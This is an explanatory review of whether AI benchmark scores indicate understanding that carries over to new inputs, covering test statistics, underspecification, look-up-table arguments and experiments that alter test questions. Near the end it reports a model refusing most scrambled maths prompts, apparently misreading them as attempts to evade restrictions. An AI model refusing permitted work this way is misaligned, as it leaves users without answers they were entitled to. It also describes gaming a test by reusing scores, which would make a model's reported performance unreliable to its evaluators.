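# Whether AI benchmarks measure understanding that carries over to new inputs

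## What a benchmark score says and what people infer from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Many current benchmarks are for large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge collections of text by predicting missing pieces of it. These models can then answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. A benchmark score is a tally of right answers, but people also take a high score in medicine or law as a sign that the model understands the subject, and they expect it to cope with cases unlike those on the test. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have used quite different methods to study when that expectation is reasonable.

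AI benchmarks in their current form emerged after grand claims about AI failed. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), early AI researchers promised DARPA, the US military's research agency, that they would solve translation or object recognition within months or a few years, and did not deliver. In the late 1980s, the agency switched to concrete problems. Everyone got the same data to build their systems with, and DARPA compared the results on data the builders had not seen. Benchmarks still work roughly like this, but people are making grand claims about AI again.

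### How a language model gets its score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon nobody can measure directly. One of its examples is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which means the model gets the point if its answer agrees with the stored one.

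Evaluators can score questions with one short answer by checking for an exact match, and multiple-choice questions by comparing letters. For essays and advice, they write a rubric that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each mark, then have people or another language model apply it. When a model does the marking, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, recommends checking the model's marks against human marks on a sample of answers.

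A language model can also give different answers to the same question, even when the setting that controls randomness is at zero, so evaluators often ask each question several times. The score depends heavily on how they combine the attempts. If a model gets a question right one time in three, averaging over attempts gives it 33% on that question. Pass@10 awards the point if any of ten attempts succeeds, so the model's chance of getting the point is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%, if the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, so a percentage means little unless readers know the scoring rule.

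### Other questions of the same kind

In the simplest case, a benchmark score is the average mark on n questions, (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, where each s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score describes performance on those n questions, but people use it to predict performance on others. In doing so, they tend to treat two inferences as one. The first is that the model will perform similarly on other questions of the same kind. The second is that the model understands the material and will therefore also do well on questions of a different kind.

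The inference to similar questions is ordinary statistics. Think of the benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population of inputs, the test distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the average on the sample is a good estimate of the average over the population:

- The test questions are independent of the model. Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close relatives of them in the training data, breaks this condition.
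- The questions are independent draws from one and the same distribution.
- There are enough of them. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the figure for the whole population could easily be 73% or 87%. With 10,000 questions the standard error is 0.4 points.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be on the test.

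Questions in language model benchmarks are mostly not drawn at random. Nobody has a list of all possible word problems to draw from, so benchmark authors write questions, borrow them from exams or use whatever is at hand. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions therefore may not reliably predict how well it would solve the same problems with large, awkward numbers, although most people would call those the same kind of question.

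An out-of-distribution input differs systematically from the inputs in a model's training data or from those on the benchmark used to test it. Researchers have to specify which comparison they mean, because a question can be unlike anything on a benchmark and still have many near-copies in the training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, add that developers train a model in stages, with different data at each. A coding request in an unusual format may resemble the general text of the first stage but nothing in the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow an instruction, though it may well have the coding knowledge the request requires.

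Developers also often keep their training data secret, so outsiders frequently cannot tell whether an input is out of distribution. One way around this is to train a small model from scratch on known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then put typos into a chosen share of the words. Typos are almost certainly new to a model trained on these stories, but nobody could say that of a commercial chatbot.

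### A table and a formula

Inferring understanding from a score is harder, and a thought experiment in *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Two imagined systems predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances for a finite list of times, and it gets 83% of the items right on a certain test. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the real falls in the table, so EQUATION gets only 76%.

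Suppose both systems are asked how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, and the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but none in between. EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, or about 30.6 metres, which is close to the truth for something like a steel ball. LOOK-UP has no entry to return. A programmer could patch it to return the nearest entry, but the two neighbours are equally near, and both are badly off, at roughly 20 and 44 metres. Averaging them would give a much better answer, about 32 metres, but a program that averages is no longer a pure table, since it relies on distance changing smoothly with time.

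How much this matters depends on how often new times come up. Suppose every test item used a time from the table, LOOK-UP fails on all other times, and EQUATION gets 76% right whether or not the time is in the table. If a share p of the questions in real use involves new times, LOOK-UP gets 83% × (1 − p) of all questions right, which drops below 76% once p passes about 8%. EQUATION is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects more than about one question in twelve to involve a new time, but the two scores alone aren't enough to show this.

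The assumption about EQUATION is generous, though. Air resistance grows with speed, so the formula becomes less accurate the longer an object falls, and for a feather it is useless from the start. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern. Someone who has only seen EQUATION do well in a vacuum might credit it with understanding falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum, and couldn't tell from those observations alone which is right.

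### What the score is evidence of

Chen and colleagues then imagine two scientists who agree on all the facts but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because it scores higher. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because it contains an explicit formula for how distance depends on time, which LOOK-UP's table contains at best implicitly.

Their disagreement reflects two kinds of accounts of understanding. On an ability-based account, understanding is what a system can do across a range of cases. This idea has precedents in Wittgenstein, who tied the meaning of a word to its use, in some behaviourists, who identified mental states with tendencies to behave, and in Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its conversation. On a model-based account, understanding is what a system represents or computes internally, which is closer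 to how psychologists talk about mental models.

It is tempting to conclude that ability-based accounts favour LOOK-UP and model-based accounts favour EQUATION, but only the part about model-based accounts is right. If the abilities that count include predicting distances for new times, then EQUATION has the ability and LOOK-UP lacks it, and nobody needs to look inside either system to say so. Dr Benchmark's mistake, if it is one, was to count too few abilities. (The philosopher Ned Block had earlier used look-up tables to argue that a system might mimic intelligence without having any understanding.)

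Defenders of a model-based account have to say which internal properties matter, and they have to deal with cases where those properties are present but don't contribute to performance. Most people would not say that someone understands gravity if their brain somehow encoded Newton's law of gravitation but they kept misapplying it. Defenders of an ability-based account have to justify inferring a general ability from a finite list of observed successes, which is the same problem as with EQUATION and the vacuum.

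The accounts also differ over what a score is. On an ability-based account, good performance over the right range of cases can itself be understanding. On a model-based account, a score can only be evidence of something else, much as a high temperature is evidence of an infection. In practice, researchers mostly treat scores as evidence, whatever their philosophy. They use GSM8K to learn about mathematical reasoning beyond its particular word problems, and even if that reasoning is purely an ability, a finite test only samples it.

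Some philosophers think understanding also depends on a system's history, so that a system understands strawberries only if the right causal chain connects it to real ones, for instance through the people who labelled its training pictures. Others think it also requires experience, so that a system that has never felt grief cannot fully understand a grieving person.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before AI researchers did, because nobody can directly observe a trait like intelligence in people either. They say a good test needs construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logic as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, I is the inference someone wants to draw, and A is whatever else must be true for I to follow. For GSM8K, M might be "90% on these problems" and I might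 be "this model can reason through several steps". A must then include the claim that the model did not get its 90% some other way, which the three statistical conditions above do not support.

The inference from a benchmark score to understanding can fail without anyone noticing. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe what happened with BERT, an early language model, on a benchmark that presents a short argument and asks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT came close to human performance. A research group then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When the researchers removed this giveaway from the dataset, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. BERT would probably have scored as well on more questions from the original source, since they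 would have had the same giveaway, but its score was very weak evidence that it could follow an argument.

Exams for people rely on assumptions about people. A high mark on the bar exam is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because among law students high marks tend to go with relevant knowledge, experience and abilities. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4 can score in the top 10% with no legal experience, and perhaps without the ability to generalise that a high mark indicates in humans. Scores can also be too low. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's write-up of a 2025 keynote lecture, describes models that sometimes gave the correct rule for a visual puzzle but the wrong answer, because they got the dimensions of the grid wrong.

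### The dispute over whether language models understand

Mitchell and Krakauer's survey sets out the dispute over whether language models understand language, as it stood in 2023. One camp pointed to benchmark results that often equalled or beat people's, and to the steady gains from larger models and more data. The other replied that training on text teaches a model the form of language without its meaning, and that people are far too ready to see understanding in anything that talks fluently. In a 2022 poll of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer also took seriously a position between the camps, that models succeed through statistical correlations at a scale no human could manage and that this is a new, nonhuman form of understanding. *A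 Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defends a different middle position, that deep learning systems often do understand, in the sense that they contain internal models that track real regularities and support reliable prediction, but that this understanding is "fractured" and falls short of the scientific ideal. Freeborn uses something close to a model-based account of understanding, while the people who cited benchmark results in 2023 relied on performance, so some of this disagreement is about what "understanding" means rather than about what the machines can do.

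### Why it matters in practice

Whether a model understands a task matters to engineers because they cannot test it on every input it might receive, even when the task is very small. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick two ten-digit numbers to add, and checking them all at a million sums a second would take about 2.6 million years. People still trust a pocket calculator with a sum that nobody has tried before, because engineers know what procedure it carries out.

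A language model accepts any text. Wang and colleagues call a deployment open-ended when nobody can list or bound in advance the ways its inputs will differ from the training data, and they argue that this is the normal situation for such models. They also note that the models often fail by giving a fluent wrong answer when they should have declined to answer, so users may not notice the error.

Anyone who uses a model for diagnosis, driving or teaching therefore relies on its behaviour in cases no one has checked. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI psychiatrist with the power to prescribe drugs for anxiety. Two officials could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to allow it, because one thinks the scores are enough to establish what the system understands and the other wants to know what produces them. With LOOK-UP and EQUATION, they could open the programs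 and read the table and the formula. But a trained language model contains billions of numbers, none of them labelled, and finding out what it computes is a research field of its own.

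## Theoretical arguments: when a test result carries over to other inputs

If new questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, a model's accuracy on them will be close to its test score. One can prove this without knowing what the model computes. Developers rely on this result when they train a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

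### The hold-out guarantee

Let p be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of the whole test distribution it would get right, and let p̂ be the share it gets right on n independent questions from that distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the two can be far apart:

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 0.043 for n = 1,000. A model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions therefore has a true accuracy between 75.7% and 84.3%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. A margin based on the standard error is narrower here, about 2.5 points either way, but it relies on an approximation that works badly for small tests and extreme scores. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any n and any p, whether the model is a look-up table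 or a system that understands the subject.

The proof relies on each mark having an expected value of p, which is true because each question comes from the test distribution. If users' questions come from a different distribution, the proof doesn't connect the model's accuracy on them to p. If the two distributions partly overlap, p still limits what that accuracy can be. Suppose 90% of users' questions come from the test distribution and the rest could be anything. A model with a true accuracy of 95% on the test distribution will then get between 85.5% and 95.5% of all users' questions right, depending on whether it gets none or all of the rest right. With no overlap, its accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

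The proof also assumes that the model does not depend on the test questions. Developers can break this assumption without training on the questions, by testing many versions and using the scores to decide what to try next. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, describe the worst case for yes-or-no questions, in which someone who has seen k scores on a test of n questions can build a model whose score is too high by an amount proportional to √(k/n). One way is to submit random answer sheets, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The resulting model does well on this test but no better than chance on other questions.

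Real developers seem to overfit to the test set much less. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress against one test set throughout each competition, and a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. So the guarantee holds fairly well in practice for new questions of the same kind.

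### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

Other kinds of questions are a problem because many different models can get the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model of epidemics, each infected person passes the disease to β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Infections then grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so a forecaster can estimate that difference from early case counts but can learn very little about β or D separately. A disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 and another with β = 0.4 and D = 10 both grow at a rate of 0.3 a day, and a forecaster looking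 at the first weeks could not tell them apart. But the equations imply that about 3% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 40% at the peak of the second.

The forecaster in this example has the right equations, because D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the same model. More counts from the early weeks would barely help, but studies of how long patients stay infectious would help because they supply information the counts lack.

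D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

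Differences between copies explain only a small part of the drop, though, because the average fell by 56 points and the copies mostly shared the same weakness. On brightened photographs they hardly differed. But changing the seed explores few of the models that training could have returned. In a wider search, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. Each predictor used a different set of gene variants to represent the same groups of closely correlated variants. The predictors did about equally well on British patients, and their ranking there had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on non-British patients.

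D'Amour and colleagues also make the argument mathematically, for a simple kind of network whose first layer is random. They show that two such networks can have indistinguishable test errors, even though a small, carefully chosen shift in the inputs roughly triples the error of one and barely affects the other.

To infer anything about other inputs, evaluators need some reason besides the score to rule out models that would get the same score but fail on those inputs. Teachers have such a reason when they test students, because they know what mistakes students tend to make.

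### What an exam assumes about the person taking it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize the teacher's reasoning in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as all poems that might be haiku. An interpretation f labels each text in X 1 if it is an instance of the concept and 0 if it isn't, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people have, and F_l is the set that language models have. A keystone set S is a smallest set of texts in X such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on S must be f* itself. Anyone who misunderstands the concept in a human way would therefore mislabel at least one text in S.

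Suppose people define a haiku in only three ways, and the first is correct: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three lines totalling 17. A 5-8-5 poem and a 6-6-5 poem then form a keystone set, because only someone using the correct definition would reject both.

| Interpretation | 5-8-5 poem | 6-6-5 poem | 5-7-5 poem about a steam engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 (correct) | reject | reject | accept |
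| 5-8-5 | accept | reject | reject |
| Three lines totalling 17 | reject | accept | accept |
| A model's rule: 5-7-5 unless the poem is about machines | reject | reject | reject |

Each poem catches only one of the two human mistakes, so the test needs both. The model in the last row passes this test but is still wrong about the steam engine. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin", after the fake villages of legend, for a question a model gets wrong about a concept whose keystone questions it answered correctly. A model that rejected every poem would also pass, because a test for people only has to catch the mistakes people make, and no person in the example rejects every poem.

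Formally, keystone sets are valid tests for language models if F_l = F_h. It is also enough for F_l to be contained in F_h, because the keystone set then catches every mistake a model could make. A particular test S can work under a still weaker condition: no interpretation in F_l, apart from f*, agrees with f* on every question in S. For example, a model might accept any poem whose last line has five syllables, a mistake outside F_h in this example. It would accept both test poems, so the examiner would know something was wrong.

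Checking this weaker condition requires some idea of what is in F_l. Mancoridis and colleagues define F_l as the interpretations of any possible language model. Under that definition the condition will usually fail, because a developer could deliberately train a model on the machine rule. Someone could also teach a child the machine rule, but exams for people work because F_h contains only the misunderstandings that occur in practice. F_l needs the same restriction to be useful. Whether the restricted F_l resembles F_h is an empirical question, though Mancoridis and colleagues found potemkins in every model they tested.

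Requiring f to equal f* on every text is also very strict, since even people who understand haiku disagree about how many syllables "fire" has. For most purposes it would be enough for f to be wrong on only a small share of the inputs that matter. If one submission in 200 is a 5-7-5 poem about machines, the machine rule is wrong 0.5% of the time. That might be fine for a poetry website, but not for a haiku competition at a railway museum, where many more of the poems would probably be about machines.

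### A table that could hold a conversation

A system could also answer every question in a test sensibly without having any general rule. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses this idea to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. The opposing view comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool, and Block mentions a 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. He therefore improves the opposing view before attacking it, by defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

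Block's counterexample is a giant look-up table for a conversation of fixed length, say one hour. Programmers list every message a judge could open with and write one sensible reply to each. They then do the same for every message the judge could send next, and so on until the table covers the full hour. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. Block (2010) wrote in an online comment that it has "the intelligence of a juke-box", even though it would pass any test of that length.

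One objection to the memorising machine is that nobody could build it. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible messages to choose from at each turn, 27 turns would give 10⁸¹ conversations, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) derives a physical limit on such machines from the capacity of space-time to store and transmit information. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) summarises the result as showing that a memorising machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

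Block agrees that the machine is impossible but argues, as a conceptual point, that if a machine without intelligence could hold the conversation even in principle, intelligence can't simply be the capacity to hold it. Some philosophers reject this argument too. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. A defender of an ability-based account could add that the table has nothing to return after the hour ends, just as LOOK-UP had nothing to return for a fall of 2.5 seconds.

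Shieber's point matters more than Block's to someone reading a test score, because the reader wants to know what probably produced the score, and a physically impossible machine did not. But the point applies only to an exhaustive table, because physics doesn't rule out a program that relies on tricks. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) makes it a ground rule that the table must be exhaustive and that a vaguely imagined set of tricks does not count.

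Suppose a model adds 1,000 random pairs of ten-digit numbers without a mistake. That result puts its error rate on random pairs below 0.3% with 95% confidence. There are far too many such pairs for the model to store all the answers, so it must be using a method that is much more compact than a list of answers and that exploits regularities in addition.

The method could still be wrong on some inputs. In 4,444,444,445 + 5,555,555,555, the last digits add up to ten and every other pair adds up to nine, so a carry passes from the last digits all the way to the first. Only about one random pair in two billion has a carry that does this, and a model that failed on all of them would almost certainly pass the test. A compact method can also be wrong in general, as BERT's reliance on words like "not" was.

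The reply is even weaker for a published benchmark. It depends on how many different questions the model might have faced, and if the 1,000 questions are fixed and public, a model can easily store all the answers. Success can rule out memorisation only if the questions are unpredictable and come from a very large range, and even then it doesn't show which regularities the model is using.

### Validity for a particular system

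If a score's meaning depends on what else could have produced it, the same score can mean different things for different systems. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* (2026) that a benchmark supports a claim about an ability only when someone has validated the benchmark and the system as a pair, and that scores from systems with different optimisation histories may need different interpretations. Suppose two models both score 95% on GSM8K's word problems. One learned from general text, while developers trained the other on thousands of problems written to look like GSM8K. Only the second model's score has an obvious alternative explanation, which is familiarity with that kind of problem.

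This also suggests that an evaluator can make F_l manageable by considering only the interpretations that one system's training could plausibly have produced, rather than those that any possible language model could have.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) emphasises that the evidence needed also depends on the claim. Paul argues in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that reliable measurement is enough for ranking methods. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* points out that models can indeed keep their order on fresh, harder questions while their scores fall.

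Schmon also treats saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models, as evidence about whether the benchmark is still valid for the models that saturate it. Researchers usually respond to saturation by writing a harder test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) gives the example of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top models were within one percentage point of each other. The standard error of the difference was about 3.4 points, so their ranking meant little.

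High benchmark scores alone seem like weak evidence that models were trained to the test. Pocket calculators get every question on an arithmetic test right because they can add. Distinguishing mastery from training to the test would require checking whether the models also improved on other tests of the same skill.

Schmon proposes that benchmark papers include a short Validity Transfer Report stating the assumptions behind applying the benchmark to a system. This is sensible, but the underlying view could require a lot of testing. Every new version of a model is strictly a new system, and if validating it means testing it widely on other inputs, the benchmark saves little work. To avoid this, evaluators would have to assume that validity usually carries over between similar systems, and that assumption could also be wrong.

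### Does a model need the true mechanism?

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues make a much stronger claim in *Exactness at Inference* (September 2026). They say that a system generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. The representation's parts and operations must correspond to those of the mechanism, which guarantees that the two agree on every admissible input. For squares, a program that multiplies x by itself meets this condition, but a network fitted to examples does not, however small its error on them.

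Much of Rocha and colleagues' case concerns ReLU networks, a common type whose output, plotted against a single input, consists of straight pieces joined together. A ReLU network trained on x² between −3 and 3 follows the curve closely with many short pieces. Beyond 3 there are no data to make it bend, so the last piece continues forever, roughly along the line 6x − 9. The same kind of network trained on |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, can stay correct at any distance. Rocha and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the network can represent the target exactly, and not simply on having enough data or a large enough network.

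They add that the data must also determine which function is correct. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but a network trained on only three of them will not produce the other 47. The epidemic forecast failed for a similar reason. Its equations were right, but the data did not determine β and D.

The parabola also provides a test of the claim. The line's error is x² − (6x − 9), which equals (x − 3)². At x = 3.5, which is outside the training range, the error is 0.25 on a true value of 12.25, or about 2%. At x = 6 it is 25%, and at x = 100 it is 94%. So the approximation does carry over to inputs some distance outside the training range. How far depends on how much error is acceptable and how sharply the true function curves. Someone who knew a limit on the curvature could work out a safe distance without knowing the function.

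EQUATION is a similar counterexample, since it predicts the fall of a steel ball well but isn't equivalent to the true mechanism, which includes air resistance. Newton's law of gravitation is also only approximately true, yet astronomers used it to predict Neptune's position before anyone had identified the planet.

Rocha and colleagues might answer that their claim is not about accuracy. They acknowledge that their criterion is "not a theorem", and they list findings that would refute it. One is a fitted approximation that keeps agreeing exactly with a mechanism not made of straight pieces, even when an adversary chooses the new inputs. A model within 1% of the truth on every input it was ever given would not refute the criterion, because its agreement would not be exact. The criterion is plausible, and nearly true by definition, if it is about exact agreement over an unlimited range. But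 if it is meant to predict which models will do well enough on new inputs, the parabola and the steel ball are counterexamples.

Exactness matters more when a system chains many steps. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any error it receives by at most L. After n steps the total error is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), a special case of a bound that Rocha and colleagues derive. With ε = 0.0001 and 20 steps, the limit is 0.002 if L = 1, but about 105 if L = 2. If L = 0.5, it stays below 0.0002 for any number of steps. Exact steps add no error. These are upper limits, so real errors may be much smaller, but they explain how a model can look nearly perfect on single steps and still fail on long problems.

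Rocha and colleagues also cite a comparison on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles whose solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Models that wrote and ran a program did better on puzzles that required precise computation or several combined concepts, while models that predicted the answer directly did better on fuzzier perceptual puzzles, where an approximation is often good enough.

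## Experiments that alter test questions or training data

Evaluators can check whether a score carries over to other inputs by changing the questions in a known way and testing the model again. Suppose a model correctly answers that twelve pens at £2 each cost £24. Adding that three of the pens are blue is a task-preserving change, because the method and the answer stay the same. Adding a 10% discount is a task-altering change, because it adds a step and makes the answer £21.60. If the model answers £18 when three pens are blue, it has probably subtracted them, which suggests it did not understand the question. Failing the discount question is weaker evidence of misunderstanding, because the model may just be bad at percentages.

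If a model's answers vary between attempts, testing it only on altered versions of questions it got right exaggerates how much the alterations lower its score. A model that gets every question right 80% of the time will get only about 80% of the selected questions right on a second attempt, even if the questions are unchanged. Evaluators therefore need to ask the original questions again, or compare scores on the original and altered versions of all the questions, including those the model first got wrong.

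### Early results

In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen released HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether a model can tell if the first sentence implies the second. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", though every word of the second sentence appears in the first. BERT did well on an ordinary benchmark for this task, but on pairs like this one it usually answered that the first sentence implied the second, and it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned that shared words signal implication, which is mostly true in the ordinary benchmark. Adding similar pairs to the training data helped a great deal, so BERT could learn the distinction, but its original training had not required it to.

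In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K, to test whether models had learned the public questions too well. The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, puts the largest difference at 15%. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't lowered scores much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues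 concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not genuinely reasoning.

### Sampling error, larger numbers and a doubtful answer key

The conclusion drawn from changing names and numbers looks weaker after a re-analysis. The standard error of a single score is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 100 questions, this gives the 4 points mentioned earlier. Generating 5,000 new versions does not reduce the uncertainty in the score on the 100 originals. The new versions also aren't 5,000 independent questions, because each template produced 50 of them.

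Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters. They let difficulty vary by template in their statistical analysis, which they repeated on 2,000 random resamplings of the templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so the effect is probably real for some models.

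The other 12 models may have got worse too. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a drop, and with 100 originals the test would miss many drops of three or four points. Chance could also explain why so many models fell, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be a little easier than the new versions, the models' scores would fall together.

The original questions do seem to have been easier. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range of numbers. For each question, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers. A question about 12 pens at £2 each gives 1.08 + 0.30 = 1.38, while one about 125 pens at £48 each gives 3.78. When they controlled for this sum, the drop in scores on the new versions was no longer significant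 in four of the eight models.

Długosz and colleagues also asked models to write a short Python function and let a computer do the arithmetic. Larger numbers were then no longer linked to errors. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop in performance on altered questions also disappeared, which suggests that phi-2 could work out what to calculate but was unreliable at calculating it. Arithmetic errors matter to someone who wants correct totals, but they are poor evidence that the model misunderstood the problems. For two other models, the researchers could find no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. However, the drop in those models appeared only with the original prompt, so unusual sensitivity to formatting could also explain it.

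More recent models lose less accuracy when questions are altered. Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions. When it reasoned in ordinary language, it got 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions right. It answered only the original correctly in 18 pairs, and only the altered version in 5. If the edits made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because many pairs share a template, but there probably was a small drop.

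One of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. A problem in Kutakh's sample describes a 111-foot flower bed planted with flowers that grow 12 inches wide, with 1.5 feet between plants. Pat already owns 17 flowers and can buy more at $6 each. The answer key gives $342, which comes from dividing 111 by 1.5 to get 74 plants. But 74 plants a foot wide, with gaps of 1.5 feet, would need a bed 183.5 feet long. Exactly 45 plants fit, so Pat needs 28 more, at a total of $168. Claude repeatedly answered about $162, which comes from allowing 2.5 feet for every plant, even though the last one needs no gap after it.

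The answer key is right only if the 1.5 feet is the distance between the centres of neighbouring plants. Kutakh treats the failure as a misunderstanding by the model, but also suggests giving such problems to people to check whether the wording is at fault. On a benchmark where models score 97%, a few questions like this can account for much of the remaining error.

### Scrambled competition problems

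Recent models still differ in how well they handle much harsher changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Some insert double negatives or give words new names. Others reverse the order of words or letters, write the text in a zigzag across a grid, or interleave it with the text of a second problem. The mathematics stays the same, and the prompt explains how to undo the transformation wherever that isn't obvious.

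GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Two models with public weights, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%, despite doing well on the ordinary problems. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but Golikov and colleagues found that this was because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its restrictions. Claude may have been able to solve the problems it refused, but the refusals are still failures for anyone who needs an answer.

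For the models that did try, part of the difficulty is reading the question. Language models receive text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and scrambling the letters breaks familiar tokens into unfamiliar pieces. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 0% on such transformations. Scores also fell when the 2024 problems ran up and down the columns of a grid instead of back and forth along the rows, from 99% to 65% for Gemini and from 16% to about 1% for Qwen3. The mathematics was identical, so these differences come from reading the text.

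Golikov and colleagues regard the difficulty as unchanged because a person with pen and paper could easily undo every transformation. But decoding is an extra step, so the harsher transformations come closer to changing the task. The double negatives and new names better test whether a model depends on familiar wording, and all the models performed relatively well on those.

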